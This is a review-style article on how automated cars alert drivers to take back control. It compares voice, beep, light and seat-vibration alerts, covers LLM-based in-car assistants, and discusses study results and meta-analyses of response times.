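If there is enough time, the car can warn the driver first and sound the take-over alarm later. For *Drivers' Individual Design Preferences of Takeover Requests in Highly Automated Driving*, an online study, Brandenburg and Epple (2019) showed 53 people film clips of eight dashboards and asked them to imagine they were texting in a self-driving car. Some clips contained only an alarm to take over immediately. Others began with a warning that roadworks were coming and the driver would have to take over soon. The sound was either a beep or a mechanical voice that read out the text on the dashboard.

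People rated the voice as more useful than the beep (65 against 56 out of 100) and more intuitive (72 against 64), but no more attractive. The favourite design had two steps with text and speech, and the least popular had a single step with a beep, text and a pictogram. Having a second step affected the rankings about twice as much as the choice between voice and beep. A pictogram made the display seem more useful with a beep but not with a voice, presumably because the voice had already explained the situation.

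Results from driving simulators are less consistent. According to Brandenburg and Epple, drivers in an experiment by Walch and colleagues also preferred two-step requests, but took over later than with one-step requests. A delay is expected if the warning gives people time to finish a sentence or put down a cup, and it is a drawback only if the handover is urgent. Epple and colleagues found that drivers responded sooner to a spoken two-step request than to one that used text and a beep.

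In the most recent of these experiments, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), 32 drivers approached a motorway exit and got either one request or a sequence of information, warning and command, in speech, moving images or both. With the sequence, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over sooner and reported more trust and less mental workload. The benefit was largest among women and among drivers who waited for the final command before acting. This is encouraging because carmakers should worry about the drivers who wait, but a planned exit is the easiest case for a voice, since the car can foresee it minutes ahead.

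### Which words, and whose voice

Word choice affects how urgent a message seems. Hellier and colleagues found in 2002 that people rate "deadly" and "danger" as more urgent than "warning", "caution" or "note". A message can also describe risks. Sun and colleagues used a plain version, "Please take over", and a longer one that also mentioned roadworks ahead and vehicles behind. The longer message could help a driver who is about to change lanes, if she has time to hear it.

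Researchers have argued for decades about whether a warning voice should be male or female. Respondents to the 2018 survey preferred the female voice, and 51% thought drivers generally prefer it because it is more pleasant. They rated the two voices about equally urgent, while earlier experiments contradict each other on urgency. Jang (2007) matched the voices for pitch and loudness and found the male one more urgent. The male voice has some practical advantage in cockpits. Arrabito (2009) found that listeners responded faster and more correctly to it, and Nixon and colleagues (1998) found female speech harder to understand at very high noise levels, up to 115 decibels. A car is far quieter, so the cockpit results may not apply there. In the survey, however, 17% of respondents thought a female voice was easier to understand in noise.

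The best voice may depend on the driver. The University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) describes a study in which people trusted an automated car more when its voice resembled their own, especially in gender. In *Similarity may be safer*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) played 49 drivers take-over requests spoken in a dominant or submissive style before roadworks or an accident. When the style matched the driver's personality, drivers turned their attention to the road sooner and drove more steadily. The match also partly offset the unsteadiness that came with the accident, which was more urgent than the roadworks.

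A car would need to know its driver's personality to use this, and it would misjudge some people. *Driving with a Speech Interaction System*, by Jonsson and Dahlbäck, suggests using a voice that mixes dominant and submissive features, which worked well for both kinds of driver in an experiment with 30 people. The experiment tested an in-car speech system, not take-over requests, so the mixture still needs testing with drivers who have only seconds to respond.

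### Cars that converse

The experiment with 24 drivers compared two styles of voice assistant. The informative one used bare statements, such as "Red light ahead". The conversational one spoke more like a passenger, for example "We are waiting for the signal to turn green." Each style came either as a voice alone or through a small humanoid robot in the car. The take-over requests themselves used the same wording in both styles, so that their length would not affect the results.

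Take-over times were nearly the same in all four versions, between 1.40 and 1.46 seconds, but the driving afterwards differed. When drivers had to change lanes for roadworks, they kept a steadier position in the lane if they had been listening to the conversational assistant, and with the voice alone they also drove more slowly. In fog, at a tunnel and when a pedestrian stepped out, they swerved less sharply. Eleven of the 24 drivers ranked the conversational voice first, more than any other version. Several complained that the informative one was bossy, and one compared it to a backseat driver.

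But drivers with the conversational assistant knew less about what was happening on the road when the researchers paused the simulation to question them. The researchers suspect that these drivers relied on the friendly voice to keep them informed. They also suggest that people drove faster with the informative voice because it irritated them. That explanation is doubtful, because annoyance ratings barely differed between the styles (3.33 against 3.10 for the voice alone, not a statistically significant difference). The study had 24 young drivers, so it's hard to be sure which of these effects would appear in a larger experiment.

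Large language models now make this kind of speech much easier to produce, and carmakers have adopted them quickly. *DriveSafe* (2026), which catalogues ways that assistants built on these models can fail, lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault, Volkswagen and General Motors among the companies that have added or are working on them. Research on Level 3 cars has mostly used the models to speak to drivers before the take-over request, to keep them ready for it.

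In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people rode in an automated car on a test track while a conversational assistant checked in with them and drew their attention to their surroundings. The assistant helped them stay alert during the monotonous ride. In *Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an assistant used speech and images to try to persuade drivers to adjust what they were doing when road conditions changed. The drivers kept more attention on the road and had less mental load.

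*Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (Inoshita, 2026) tests warnings written by a language model. Today's systems would give a tired driver who is on the phone while changing lanes in heavy traffic only a stock reminder to focus on driving. Inoshita's system uses camera footage to classify the traffic, the car's movement, and the driver's behaviour and emotion. It combines these into a risk score, and the language model then writes a message to fit. The messages scored 9.1% higher for relevance to the situation than those of a rule-based system. Message quality fell most when the software misread the driver's emotion, which is hard to judge reliably from a face. Fairly small models that could run inside the car wrote better messages than larger ones reached over the internet.

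Fixed rules and other language models scored these messages, and no driver heard them. The experiment therefore shows that the text suits the situation by those measures, but not whether drivers would respond to it sooner. Generated speech seems poorly suited to urgent take-over requests anyway, because a model needs time to compose its sentence and may write a long one, while a recording starts at once and always lasts the same time. Using a fixed tone and phrase for urgent requests, and keeping any generated explanation for unhurried handovers, would avoid these delays.

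Conversation also takes up drivers' attention. Inoshita cites a 2025 experiment by Dittrich and colleagues that found an assistant's conversational style affected how much it distracted drivers, and concludes that natural conversation is not necessarily safe. However, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found that holding a conversation or doing a memory task before a take-over affected drivers' control of the car less than the type of hazard did. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians than for a crashed car.

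### Where sound fails

Other sounds can mask an alert, making it harder or impossible to hear. Masking is strongest when the competing sound is loud and close in pitch to the alert. Tyres and engine produce mostly low-pitched noise, and the inside of a car at motorway speed is typically around 65 to 70 decibels. Sun and colleagues' basic beep, at 50 to 70 decibels and 200 to 300 hertz, would be easy to miss in a real car, though it may have been clear in a simulator. Road noise masks a higher-pitched alert less, but such an alert is harder for older drivers to hear because they usually lose their hearing for high notes first.

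Music and films add to the problem, and Level 3 automation encourages both. A car can turn down its own stereo when it issues a request, but it may have no control over a driver's headphones. Interference affects speech more than tones, because half a beep is enough to alert a driver, whereas half a sentence may leave out the instruction. A phone call can interfere with a voice message in the same way. Respondents to the 2018 survey heard the recordings without added background noise, so their liking for voices doesn't show how well drivers would understand voice messages over other sounds.

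Making an alert louder prevents other sounds from masking it but also makes it more annoying. The horn in the survey was among the sounds people found most urgent, and it was by far the most annoying. Speech is less irritating at first, but it may become more so with repeated use. In the experiment by Forster and colleagues, the one driver who preferred the plain tone said that the voice could become annoying if it spoke too often. The drivers heard the voice for only 10 minutes, so their comfort with it is weak evidence of how they would find it on a daily commute.

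Annoyed drivers may stop listening or look for a way to switch the sound off. Bazilinskyy and colleagues say preferences are worth studying because people who dislike a warning may stop using the system. Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) found that false alarms made drivers comply less with urgent warnings in sound and light, but not with less urgent, purely visual ones. This supports using harsh sounds only when they are needed and starting planned handovers with something gentler.

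Passengers also hear sound alerts. A sound can wake a sleeping child, and an urgent voice ordering the driver to take over immediately may frighten passengers who can do nothing about it. Voice messages also depend on the driver knowing the language. The survey used English voices and the magazine experiment used a German one, and a driver who has hired a car abroad may understand neither. That driver would still recognise a beep as a warning of some kind, which is another reason to play the tone before the voice message.

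Drivers who are deaf or hard of hearing can miss both tones and voice messages. The usual remedy, named in the title of *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), is an alert that also reaches the driver through another sense.

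## Vibration alerts

A driver can feel her seat vibrate even if she is looking down at a phone, wearing headphones or otherwise unable to hear a tone, and the vibration doesn't wake a child in the back. Most researchers put small vibration motors in the seat because her body stays against the seat and belt during an automated drive, while her hands and feet may be off the wheel and pedals.

Drivers usually notice vibration alerts and respond quickly. Researchers have had far less success using vibration to tell drivers where the danger is or what to do about it.

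### How the skin senses vibration

Petermeijer, de Winter and Bengler (2016), in *Vibrotactile displays*, review how people feel vibration. People can feel vibrations from 0.4 to 1,000 hertz through several kinds of nerve ending, each with its own range. The most useful for an alert are the Pacinian corpuscles, which respond to roughly 40 to 800 hertz and are most sensitive at 250 to 300. They combine vibration over area and time, so people can feel a weaker vibration if it covers more skin or lasts longer. Meissner corpuscles, which work best at 30 to 50 hertz, hardly do this. Spreading motors over the whole seat therefore makes an alert easier to feel mainly when the motors vibrate above about 50 hertz.

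Many experimental seats vibrate at 50 or 60 hertz, far below the frequencies the skin senses best. This is probably because the usual cheap motor spins an off-centre weight, so raising the frequency also raises the strength.

A vibrating seat acts on some of the driver's least sensitive skin. A fingertip can detect a 200-hertz vibration of 0.07 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while the belly and buttocks need 4 to 14 micrometres. Sensitivity also falls with age, and women tend to feel a given vibration more strongly than men. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, some participants had difficulty feeling the seat vibrate, and the intensity seemed strong to some and weak to others. Designers can't solve this just by making every seat shake harder, because strong vibrations annoy people and those larger than 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres generally hurt.

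The vibration also has to reach the driver's skin. A thick coat weakens it, and a driver who leans away from the backrest won't feel the motors there. Engine vibration and rough roads can hide an alert, much as road noise hides a beep.

Gallace and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to changes in a vibration while turning a steering wheel. If reaching for the wheel has a similar effect, drivers feel the alert best in the first second or so, before they start to move. Any important details should therefore come early in the alert.

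Few experiments reproduce the shaking of a real car. In *Haptic Icons*, drivers tried vibration patterns in a moving simulator with realistic road noise and vibration. They rated some patterns as supporting changes between driving modes better than conventional sounds did, but these ratings don't measure how often drivers missed an alert.

### What a vibration can convey

A designer can vary a vibration's frequency, strength, timing and place on the body. In their survey, Petermeijer and colleagues recommend using timing and place to convey information. Frequency is hard to use because changing the strength also changes the frequency people feel. Strength has only three or four usable levels between barely noticeable and painful. By contrast, people can detect pulses and gaps as short as 10 milliseconds and distinguish vibrations 4 centimetres apart anywhere on the body. They prefer pulses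 of 50 to 200 milliseconds and often find longer ones annoying. As with beeps, shorter gaps feel more urgent.

A seat with dozens of motors could in principle produce many different warnings. Fitch and colleagues tested how many warnings drivers can handle by combining pulse patterns and locations into one, three or seven different warnings. Response time here ends with the driver's first reaction, such as lifting a foot off the accelerator.

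| Warnings to tell apart | Correct steering or braking | Meaning named correctly | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.80 s |
| 3 | 94% | 98% | 0.92 s |
| 7 | 95% | 84% | 1.22 s |

Fitch and colleagues concluded that drivers can handle up to three warnings without much extra work. Drivers take 0.42 seconds longer to respond with seven warnings than with one, and a car at 120 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. People generally take longer to decide when they have more options, and drivers who are unsure what a vibration meant have nothing to look at again.

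Larger sets of vibration messages have worked in the laboratory. Brown, Brewster and Purchase built nine messages from three rhythms and three degrees of roughness, and people recognised the rhythm 93% of the time and the roughness 80%. But they had to learn the messages first, and a driver who gets a take-over request a few times a year would probably forget them. Overlapping messages are also hard to tell apart. Helicopter pilots did worse when vibrations showed both where they were drifting and where they should go than when vibrations showed only where they should go.

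In a take-over request, vibration can convey only a simple warning and perhaps a direction. Most experiments on vibration patterns test whether drivers can use the direction.

### One side of the seat, or a moving wave

The simplest way to indicate a direction is to vibrate one side of the seat. A designer can also switch on neighbouring motors in turn, so that the driver feels the vibration move to the left or right.

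Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017), in *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, tested still and moving seat vibrations on 18 drivers aged 22 to 78. The simulated car drove itself in the middle lane of a motorway at 120 km/h. About every 90 seconds, a stationary car appeared 223 metres ahead, giving the driver 7 seconds to avoid it. The seat vibrated to show which way to change lanes, without any sound or light. In the still pattern, 12 motors on one side of the seat pulsed three times for half a second each. In the moving pattern, the vibration crossed the seat column by column towards the side the driver should move to.

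The drivers knew what the patterns meant. They first felt them in a parked simulator and reported the direction. They then drove two sessions, one with no other task and one with a memory task in which they repeated the number they had heard two numbers earlier.

| Session | Still pattern, correct | Moving pattern, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, reporting the direction | 94% | 89% |
| Automated drive | 87% | 79% |
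| Automated drive with memory task | 81% | 74% |

The researchers expected the moving pattern to be easier to recognise. Drivers recognised the still one slightly better throughout, though neither this difference nor the decline from session to session was statistically significant. They also responded significantly faster to the still pattern, first touching the wheel (measured as a turn of 0.25 degrees) after 1.95 seconds, compared with 2.10 for the moving one. During the memory task, the times were 1.80 and 2.07 seconds.

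A vibration that moves to the left has to start on the right, so for the first 0.2 seconds it feels much like a still vibration on the right, and the driver has to wait to tell which it is. The moving pattern also starts with half as many motors as the still one, and people feel vibration less strongly over a smaller area. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that vibrations moving towards the body sped up braking, but their drivers had to brake whichever way the vibration moved, so they didn't need to work out a direction.

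A driver who guesses between left and right is correct half the time, so these percentages overstate how often drivers recognised the direction. If drivers either recognised it or guessed, a score of 81% means they recognised it about 60% of the time, and 74% means just under half. Mistakes had no consequences here because both neighbouring lanes were empty and the drivers knew it. On a real motorway, one of those lanes may be full. Schwalk and colleagues argue that drivers should recognise a crucial warning almost every time.

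### Why drivers do not steer where the vibration points

Drivers seem to ignore which side an alert comes from if they haven't learned that it matters. In *Take-over again* (Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2017), 24 drivers did a circle-search task on a tablet while the car drove itself. As in the previous experiment, a stationary car was 7 seconds ahead and both neighbouring lanes were free. The alert was two short pulses in the seat, two beeps, or both together. It came from the left, the right or both sides, but the researchers didn't tell the drivers this.

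| Side of the signal | Passed on the left | Passed on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 116 | 10 |
| Right | 113 | 13 |
| Both | 111 | 13 |

Drivers passed on the left in 90% of the 376 take-overs, whichever side the signal came from. With vibration alone, they passed on the right in 2 of 42 take-overs when the right side of the seat vibrated, and in 2 of 42 when the left side did. Most drivers hadn't noticed that the side varied.

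Traffic rules probably explain the preference for the left, since the experiment took place in Munich and German law forbids overtaking on the right on motorways. A ten-year driving habit is likely to outweigh a faint cue that the driver does not know about, especially when she has just looked up from a demanding search.

A driver who notices which side a vibration is on may still not know what it means, since a vibration on the right could mean "steer right" or "danger on the right". In simple laboratory tasks, people respond faster towards a signal than away from it, but in realistic driving, when they can see the hazard, they tend to respond faster away from it. Straughn, Gray and Tan found that signals on the side of the hazard worked better for early warnings, while signals on the free side worked better for late ones. Citroën and Chevrolet have sold cars whose seats vibrate when the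 car leaves its lane, and with most lane-departure warnings the driver is meant to steer away from the signal. Someone used to such a car could easily mistake a vibration meaning "go right" for a warning to keep left.

Drivers also look before they steer. In the experiment with still and moving patterns, drivers looked at the road ahead first and to one side only after about 50 metres, or 1.5 seconds. By then drivers can see the blocked lane for themselves, and they have good reason to trust their eyes more than the vibration in the seat. Petermeijer, de Winter and Bengler conclude that a directional vibration can work better than a non-directional one only if it helps the driver look in the right place.

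Gruden, Tomažič and colleagues (2022), in *A user study of directional tactile and auditory user interfaces*, report a much better result with drivers who had practised. Their 36 drivers played Tetris on a phone while the car drove at 110 km/h through fog, and each request came 6 seconds before a roadblock. One group felt vibrations from six motors in the seat, the other heard an alarm from a Boeing 747, and both saw a red light strip. The signal came from the blocked side when two of the three lanes were blocked, and from both sides when the whole road was blocked and the driver had to brake. Drivers steered or braked as intended in 93.1% of take-overs, with no significant difference between seat and sound.

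Drivers could have got the same answer from the road, because with two lanes blocked only one way was open. The score therefore shows that the signals didn't mislead drivers, but not that drivers relied on them. The same problem affects another finding. Drivers took control 0.49 seconds sooner when the signal came from both sides. Takeover time was measured from the request until the driver turned the wheel 4 degrees, pressed the brake pedal 10% or pressed a button. Gruden and colleagues suggest that these drivers had less to work out and felt more urgency. But the road changed whenever the signal did, and a completely blocked road also leaves less to decide than a partly blocked one.

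The evidence better supports using directional alerts to guide drivers' eyes. *Effects of directional takeover request interfaces on drivers' gaze behaviour*, a review and meta-analysis, found that directional requests drew drivers' gaze towards hazards and made the take-over less mentally demanding. Their effect on mirror checks and glances at the road varied with the type and position of the alert. In an experiment by Telpaz and colleagues, a grid of 27 motors in the seat showed in which lane cars were approaching from behind, and drivers checked their mirrors more often than they did without it. Drivers can safely act on such a cue even if they misread it, since a needless look in the mirror is much less dangerous than a turn into the wrong lane.

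### Pulses that quicken as the hazard gets closer

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Development of a Tactile Takeover Warning System*, combined direction with urgency. Their seat had ten motors. Three on one side of the cushion meant "steer this way", and the four in the backrest meant "brake". Each pulse lasted 200 milliseconds, and the gap before the next one shrank as the car approached the hazard, according to the formula

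gap = 38.07 × T + 1.41

where T is the time to collision in seconds and the gap is in milliseconds. With 8 seconds left, the gap is 306 milliseconds and the driver feels about two pulses a second. With 2 seconds left, it is 78 milliseconds and she feels almost four. The strength stays the same throughout. That seems a sensible choice, because at least one earlier experiment found that a vibration that grew stronger did no better than a constant one.

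Twenty-four drivers played Tetris in a simulator and took over in response to either this alert or a standard one, in which all ten motors gave three pulses with fixed gaps of 240 milliseconds. They learned beforehand what each signal meant. The paper doesn't state which action marked the end of the take-over time.

| Condition | Standard alert | New alert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds to collision | 2.05 s | 1.75 s |
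| 8 seconds to collision | 3.12 s | 2.04 s |
| Sunny | 2.68 s | 1.94 s |
| Light fog | 2.42 s | 1.89 s |
| Heavy fog | 2.67 s | 1.85 s |

Drivers responded significantly faster to the new alert in every condition. Because it added direction and quickening pulses at the same time, the experiment can't separate their effects. But the quickening can hardly explain the gain when drivers had 8 seconds to collision. According to the formula, the new alert then starts with longer gaps than the standard one, and its gaps stay longer until 6.3 seconds remain. By then 1.7 seconds have passed and many drivers are already taking over, yet the new alert saved the most time in this condition, over a second. The direction may explain this gain, or it may be that the standard alert stopped after about a second while the new one seems to have continued.

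The simulated car didn't shake, and Shi and colleagues warn that motor vibration and uneven roads could mask the signal in a real one. This masking would probably affect a code that depends on changes of a few dozen milliseconds more than a plain warning.

### An alert without an instruction

A vibration has no obvious meaning until the driver learns one, unlike a voice message or a symbol. Drivers already associate vibration with several other events, such as an incoming call or the car drifting out of its lane.

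Müller and Abendroth (2021) tested a vibration alert in *Übernahmeaufforderungen beim hochautomatisierten Fahren mit fahrfremden Tätigkeiten*, a German study of which alerts suit take-over requests. Thirty drivers did a memory task on a tablet until the automation failed and a mat of 21 motors vibrated under and behind them. The drivers often didn't know exactly what to do. By contrast, drivers in a companion experiment saw a red light strip pulse along the dashboard and doors, and said it drew their attention to the windscreen and so to the road. Drivers rated the vibration as less urgent than the light, and as less urgent and less helpful than a combined alert of vibration, light and sound.

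All the drivers resumed control. On average, they turned the wheel or pressed a pedal sooner after the vibration than after the light. A quick response to a vibration is poor evidence that the driver has understood it, because a jolt in the back makes people sit up and reach for the wheel whether or not they know why.

Experiments with instructed drivers suggest that training solves part of the problem, but it doesn't help someone who has just hired the car. Patterns that resemble their meaning might help such drivers. In an experiment by Schwalk and colleagues, people found a vibration that moved from the seat cushion up the backrest suitable for "you drive now", and one that moved down and forwards suitable for "the car drives now". Older participants recognised all the patterns less well, which fits the loss of sensitivity with age.

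The car can also use another alert to give the instruction. Salzer and colleagues put eight motors on people's thighs and asked them which direction the vibration indicated. People were right about 74% of the time with vibration alone and 95% when sound and a picture were added. Since a picture alone scored 99%, the improvement probably came from the picture rather than from combining the senses. In Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter's experiment, 72% of drivers in the end wanted vibration together with sound or light, and only 17% wanted vibration alone.

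### Where on the body

Fingertips are far more sensitive than buttocks, so alerts to the hand may work better than alerts through the seat. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Applied Ergonomics*, pooled 19 studies of how fast drivers respond to take-over requests they feel. Drivers often responded faster to alerts to the hand than to alerts through the seat, although the difference depended on the circumstances. They generally responded faster to touch than to visual alerts, particularly when their other activity kept their eyes busy, and combined alerts could be faster still than touch alone.

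The researchers also compared touch with sound, but their abstract reports no advantage for either. Basic laboratory tests suggest that any difference is small. People respond to a simple touch in about 155 milliseconds, to a sound in 150 and to a light in 190. A stronger reason than speed for choosing vibration over sound is that drivers may not hear an alert if the cabin is noisy, they are wearing headphones or they have hearing loss.

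A vibrating steering wheel works well as a lane-departure warning because the driver is already holding it. Hwang and Ryu found that people turned the wheel towards a vibration on its left or right correctly about 90% of the time. But a driver who is reading in a Level 3 car isn't touching the wheel, so she would feel the alert only after something else had prompted her to take hold of it. Borojeni and colleagues (2017) tested similar cues in the wheel, and according to Gruden and colleagues, the cues only reassured drivers about decisions they had already made.

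Wearable devices avoid this difficulty. *Informing drivers via wearable devices* compared vibrations at the ear, wrist, abdomen and shin with 36 drivers in a simulator. Drivers reacted fastest to vibrations at the ear and braked hardest after those at the shin. They liked the wrist best, though they reacted slightly more slowly to it. The researchers recommend the ear for urgent take-overs and the wrist for routine ones. A car maker couldn't rely on either device, since the driver may not be wearing it or its battery may be flat, but a wristband could supplement seat vibrations for drivers who barely feel them. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* also suggests trying the wrist or the feet.

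Mid-air ultrasound could also alert drivers through bare skin without contact. An array of small loudspeakers focuses sound too high to hear on one point, where the pressure is strong enough to feel. *Exploring the impact of haptic feedback locations and mid-air haptic technology* (2026) compared it with ordinary vibration on the hand and face, using 32 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. Drivers consistently reacted and took over faster with vibration. They liked that ultrasound didn't require them to touch or wear anything, but doubted that the system could reliably track their hand or face.

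In the same experiment, the choice between hand and face mainly affected how the alert felt. Drivers found it more pleasant on the hand, and more noticeable but less comfortable on the face. *Exploring the Impact of Haptic Feedback Locations and Mid-air Haptic Technology*, a conference paper with almost the same title, also had 32 participants and found significantly faster simple reactions to alerts on the face than on the hand. The two results are compatible because a simple reaction involves little more than noticing the signal, whereas a take-over also includes looking up, understanding the road and moving the hands. Those steps can easily offset a gain of a fraction of a second in noticing the alert.

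## Response times and driving quality compared

Drivers respond much later to a light alone than to a sound or a vibration, unless the light is hard to overlook. Among alerts that include a sound or a vibration, response times usually differ by a few tenths of a second, and the urgency of the situation affects them more than the choice of alert does. Some of the alerts with the fastest responses also lead drivers to steer and brake more sharply, so response times alone are not enough to determine which alert is best.

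### What the pooled experiments show

Zhang and colleagues analysed the effect of the alert in two ways that seem to contradict each other. Their within-study analysis compared conditions inside the same experiment, so the simulator and traffic scene stayed the same and only the alert changed. Drivers took back control an average of 1.41 seconds sooner with a sound than with a light alone, and the average gain with vibration was the same. A car at 120 km/h travels 47 metres in that time.

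Each of these averages comes from five or fewer experiments. The researchers' statistical test measures how consistently the differences point the same way. Five experiments can't give a significant result at the usual 5% level even if they all agree, because that would happen by chance 6% of the time. One extreme result can also change such a small average a lot. Politis and colleagues (2015) found a gap of 4.67 seconds between text and speech, which would add 0.93 seconds to an average of five experiments.

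In the between-study analysis, Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature of an experiment correlated with the 520 mean take-over times. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.12 for alerts with a sound, −0.11 for alerts with a vibration and 0.04 for alerts with something to see. Urgency had a much stronger correlation of −0.44, meaning drivers took over sooner in urgent scenes, and the correlation for holding a device such as a phone was 0.30. The raw averages even seem unfavourable to sound, since drivers took over after 2.80 seconds in conditions with a sound and 2.33 seconds in those without.

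The two analyses differ because they compare different things. Only 84 of the 520 means came from conditions without a sound, and 34 of those had no take-over request at all. Experiments without a request tended to use Level 2 cars, whose drivers had a head start because they were supposed to be watching the road and could see the hazard for themselves. The other 50 means include vibration alerts as well as lights, so the conditions without a sound often didn't test a light alone. Because there were so few of these conditions, the presence of a sound also can't explain much of the variation between experiments.

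Zhang and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while allowing for some experiments being slower overall than others. The model uses the logarithm of the take-over time, so each feature multiplies the time by a fixed factor. A sound multiplies it by e^−0.213, or 0.81, and a vibration by e^−0.180, or 0.84. Adding a visual alert made no significant difference. The first row of the table shows the most common conditions, in which a driver in a Level 3 car has a visual task but nothing in her hands and hears an alert in an urgent situation. Each later row changes one feature.

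| Conditions | Estimated mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Most common conditions | 2.15 s |
| Vibration added | 1.80 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

By these estimates, removing the sound slows drivers' responses by about half a second, nearly as much as giving them a phone to hold. Drivers take 1.28 seconds longer to respond when the scene is not urgent, though they may simply be using the time they have.

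Zhang and colleagues conclude that the kind of alert has relatively minor effects. They recommend preparing and training drivers, and giving them more time through better sensors or messages from other vehicles, over inventing new alerts that may save little time. Their advice seems right for choosing between two alerts that both include a sound or a vibration, but it is poor guidance on whether a car can rely on a light alone.

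### Seven combinations side by side

In 2015, Politis and colleagues tested visual, sound and vibration alerts, alone and in every combination (seven in all), with 21 drivers who were playing a game on a tablet. Kim and colleagues list the mean time drivers took to press a button to take over.

The alerts in that experiment were worded messages that drivers heard, read or felt as vibration. In *Using Multimodal Displays to Signify Critical Handovers of Control to Distracted Autonomous Car Drivers*, Politis, Brewster and Pollick (2017) reused the most urgent message: "Danger! Collision Imminent. You have control!" Their spoken version lasted 2.7 seconds, and the vibration had the same length and almost the same average pitch.

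In *Multimodal warning design for take-over request in conditionally automated driving* (2020), Yun and Yang used plain signals instead. A red circle 19 millimetres across flashed on a head-up display, a loudspeaker beeped rapidly, and nine motors in the seat pulsed. The 41 drivers, aged 22 to 33, typed on a phone, watched videos, read cartoons or played a tablet game. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h until it detected a broken-down car 167 metres ahead, which left a time budget of 6 seconds. Drivers took over by steering, braking or accelerating, and Yun and Yang also timed the lane change that followed.

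| Alert | Word messages: button press | Plain signals: response | Plain signals: lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 6.91 s | 19.93 s | 42.36 s |
| Sound only | 2.24 s | 2.20 s | 7.76 s |
| Vibration only | 2.85 s | 2.11 s | 8.13 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.12 s | 2.32 s | 8.00 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.32 s | 2.21 s | 7.12 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.37 s | 1.73 s | 7.42 s |
| All three | 2.21 s | 1.75 s | 7.19 s |

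Visual alerts alone did badly in both experiments. Politis and colleagues put their text on the simulator screen, and drivers who were looking at the tablet often missed it, so some didn't know that they now had control of the car. In the experiment by Yun and Yang, the average response took 19.93 seconds, more than three times the 6-second budget, and on a real road the car would already have reached the broken-down one. That average probably depends partly on when the experimenter told drivers who had not responded to take over.

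Response times for the other six alerts are much closer together. With word messages, vibration on its own was the only alert significantly slower than the rest, perhaps because drivers had to work out what the vibrations meant. Vibration did well in Yun and Yang's study, where the seat gave a simple pulse at 200 to 250 hertz, close to the frequencies the skin feels best.

Neither experiment shows a clear gain from adding a third sense. In each, drivers responded about as quickly to the best two-sense alert as to the three-sense one. The best pair was visual and sound in one experiment and visual and vibration in the other. Yun and Yang nevertheless rate the three-sense alert best when they consider all their measures together, including heart rate and skin conductance. Judging from the degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, their statistical tests seem to cover 28 of the 41 drivers.

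Adding vibration to sound did not shorten the response in either experiment (2.32 against 2.24 seconds with words, 2.21 against 2.20 with plain signals). The model by Zhang and colleagues gives each feature its own fixed factor, so it implies that vibration shortens the response by 16% whether or not the driver also hears a sound. These two experiments give reason to doubt that.

Other experiments support the ranking but not the size of the gaps. Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter (2017), with 101 drivers, and Yoon and colleagues (2019) also found that drivers responded slowest to a visual alert alone, but by less than a second. Adding a third sense can slow drivers down. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the mean response time was 5.64 seconds for all three senses, compared with 3.84 seconds for a visual alert and sound.

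### Why a second sense helps more than a third

A driver who misses one signal may notice another. Suppose she misses a light 30% of the time, a vibration 10% and a sound 10%, and missing one doesn't change her chance of missing the others. She would miss both the light and the vibration 3% of the time, and all three 0.3%. Adding the vibration to the light would prevent 27 misses in every 100 requests, and adding the sound would prevent about 3 more.

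Combined signals also help a driver who would have noticed any one of them alone, because she can respond to whichever she notices first. If each signal independently takes 0.3 seconds to notice half the time and 0.5 seconds otherwise, one signal takes 0.4 seconds on average. Two signals are both slow only a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 0.35 seconds, and with three it falls to 0.325. These savings are small compared with a take-over time of two seconds, most of which is spent looking up, moving the hands and deciding what to do. They may be even smaller in practice, since a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a game is likely to miss several signals at once.

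Two warnings can produce similar average response times even when drivers miss fewer of one. In *The comparison of auditory, tactile and multimodal warnings*, Geitner, Biondi and colleagues (2019) gave drivers tasks that kept one sense busy and warned them of an emergency braking event. Drivers responded about equally fast to sound alone and to sound with vibration, and significantly more slowly to vibration alone. They missed fewer warnings and made fewer false responses with the combined warning than with sound alone. However, they rated both warnings that included sound as significantly more startling than vibration alone.

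Protection against missed alerts is a better reason to combine alerts than a response a tenth of a second faster. An alert to a second sense can still reach a driver who misses the first because of noise, headphones, a thick coat or looking away. Adding a third sense helps mainly when one of the other two has already failed.

### How visible the light is

Müller and Abendroth fitted a strip of 97 red lights along the dashboard and front doors. The strip was much harder to overlook than a small icon. It spanned 180 to 200 degrees, roughly the whole field of view, and pulsed 2.6 times a second. They compared it with a vibrating mat, and with a combination of the strip, the mat and a one-second 440-hertz tone that sounded every two seconds. Response time ended when the driver turned the wheel by 2 degrees or moved a pedal by more than 10%. The figures are averages across three scenarios in which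 the automation failed.

| Alert | Mean response | Standard deviation | Drivers | Non-driving task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light strip | 1.89 s | 0.60 s | 19 | Own smartphone |
| Vibration | 1.39 s | 0.27 s | 30 | Memory task on a tablet |
| All three | 1.17 s | 0.20 s | 30 | Memory task on a tablet |

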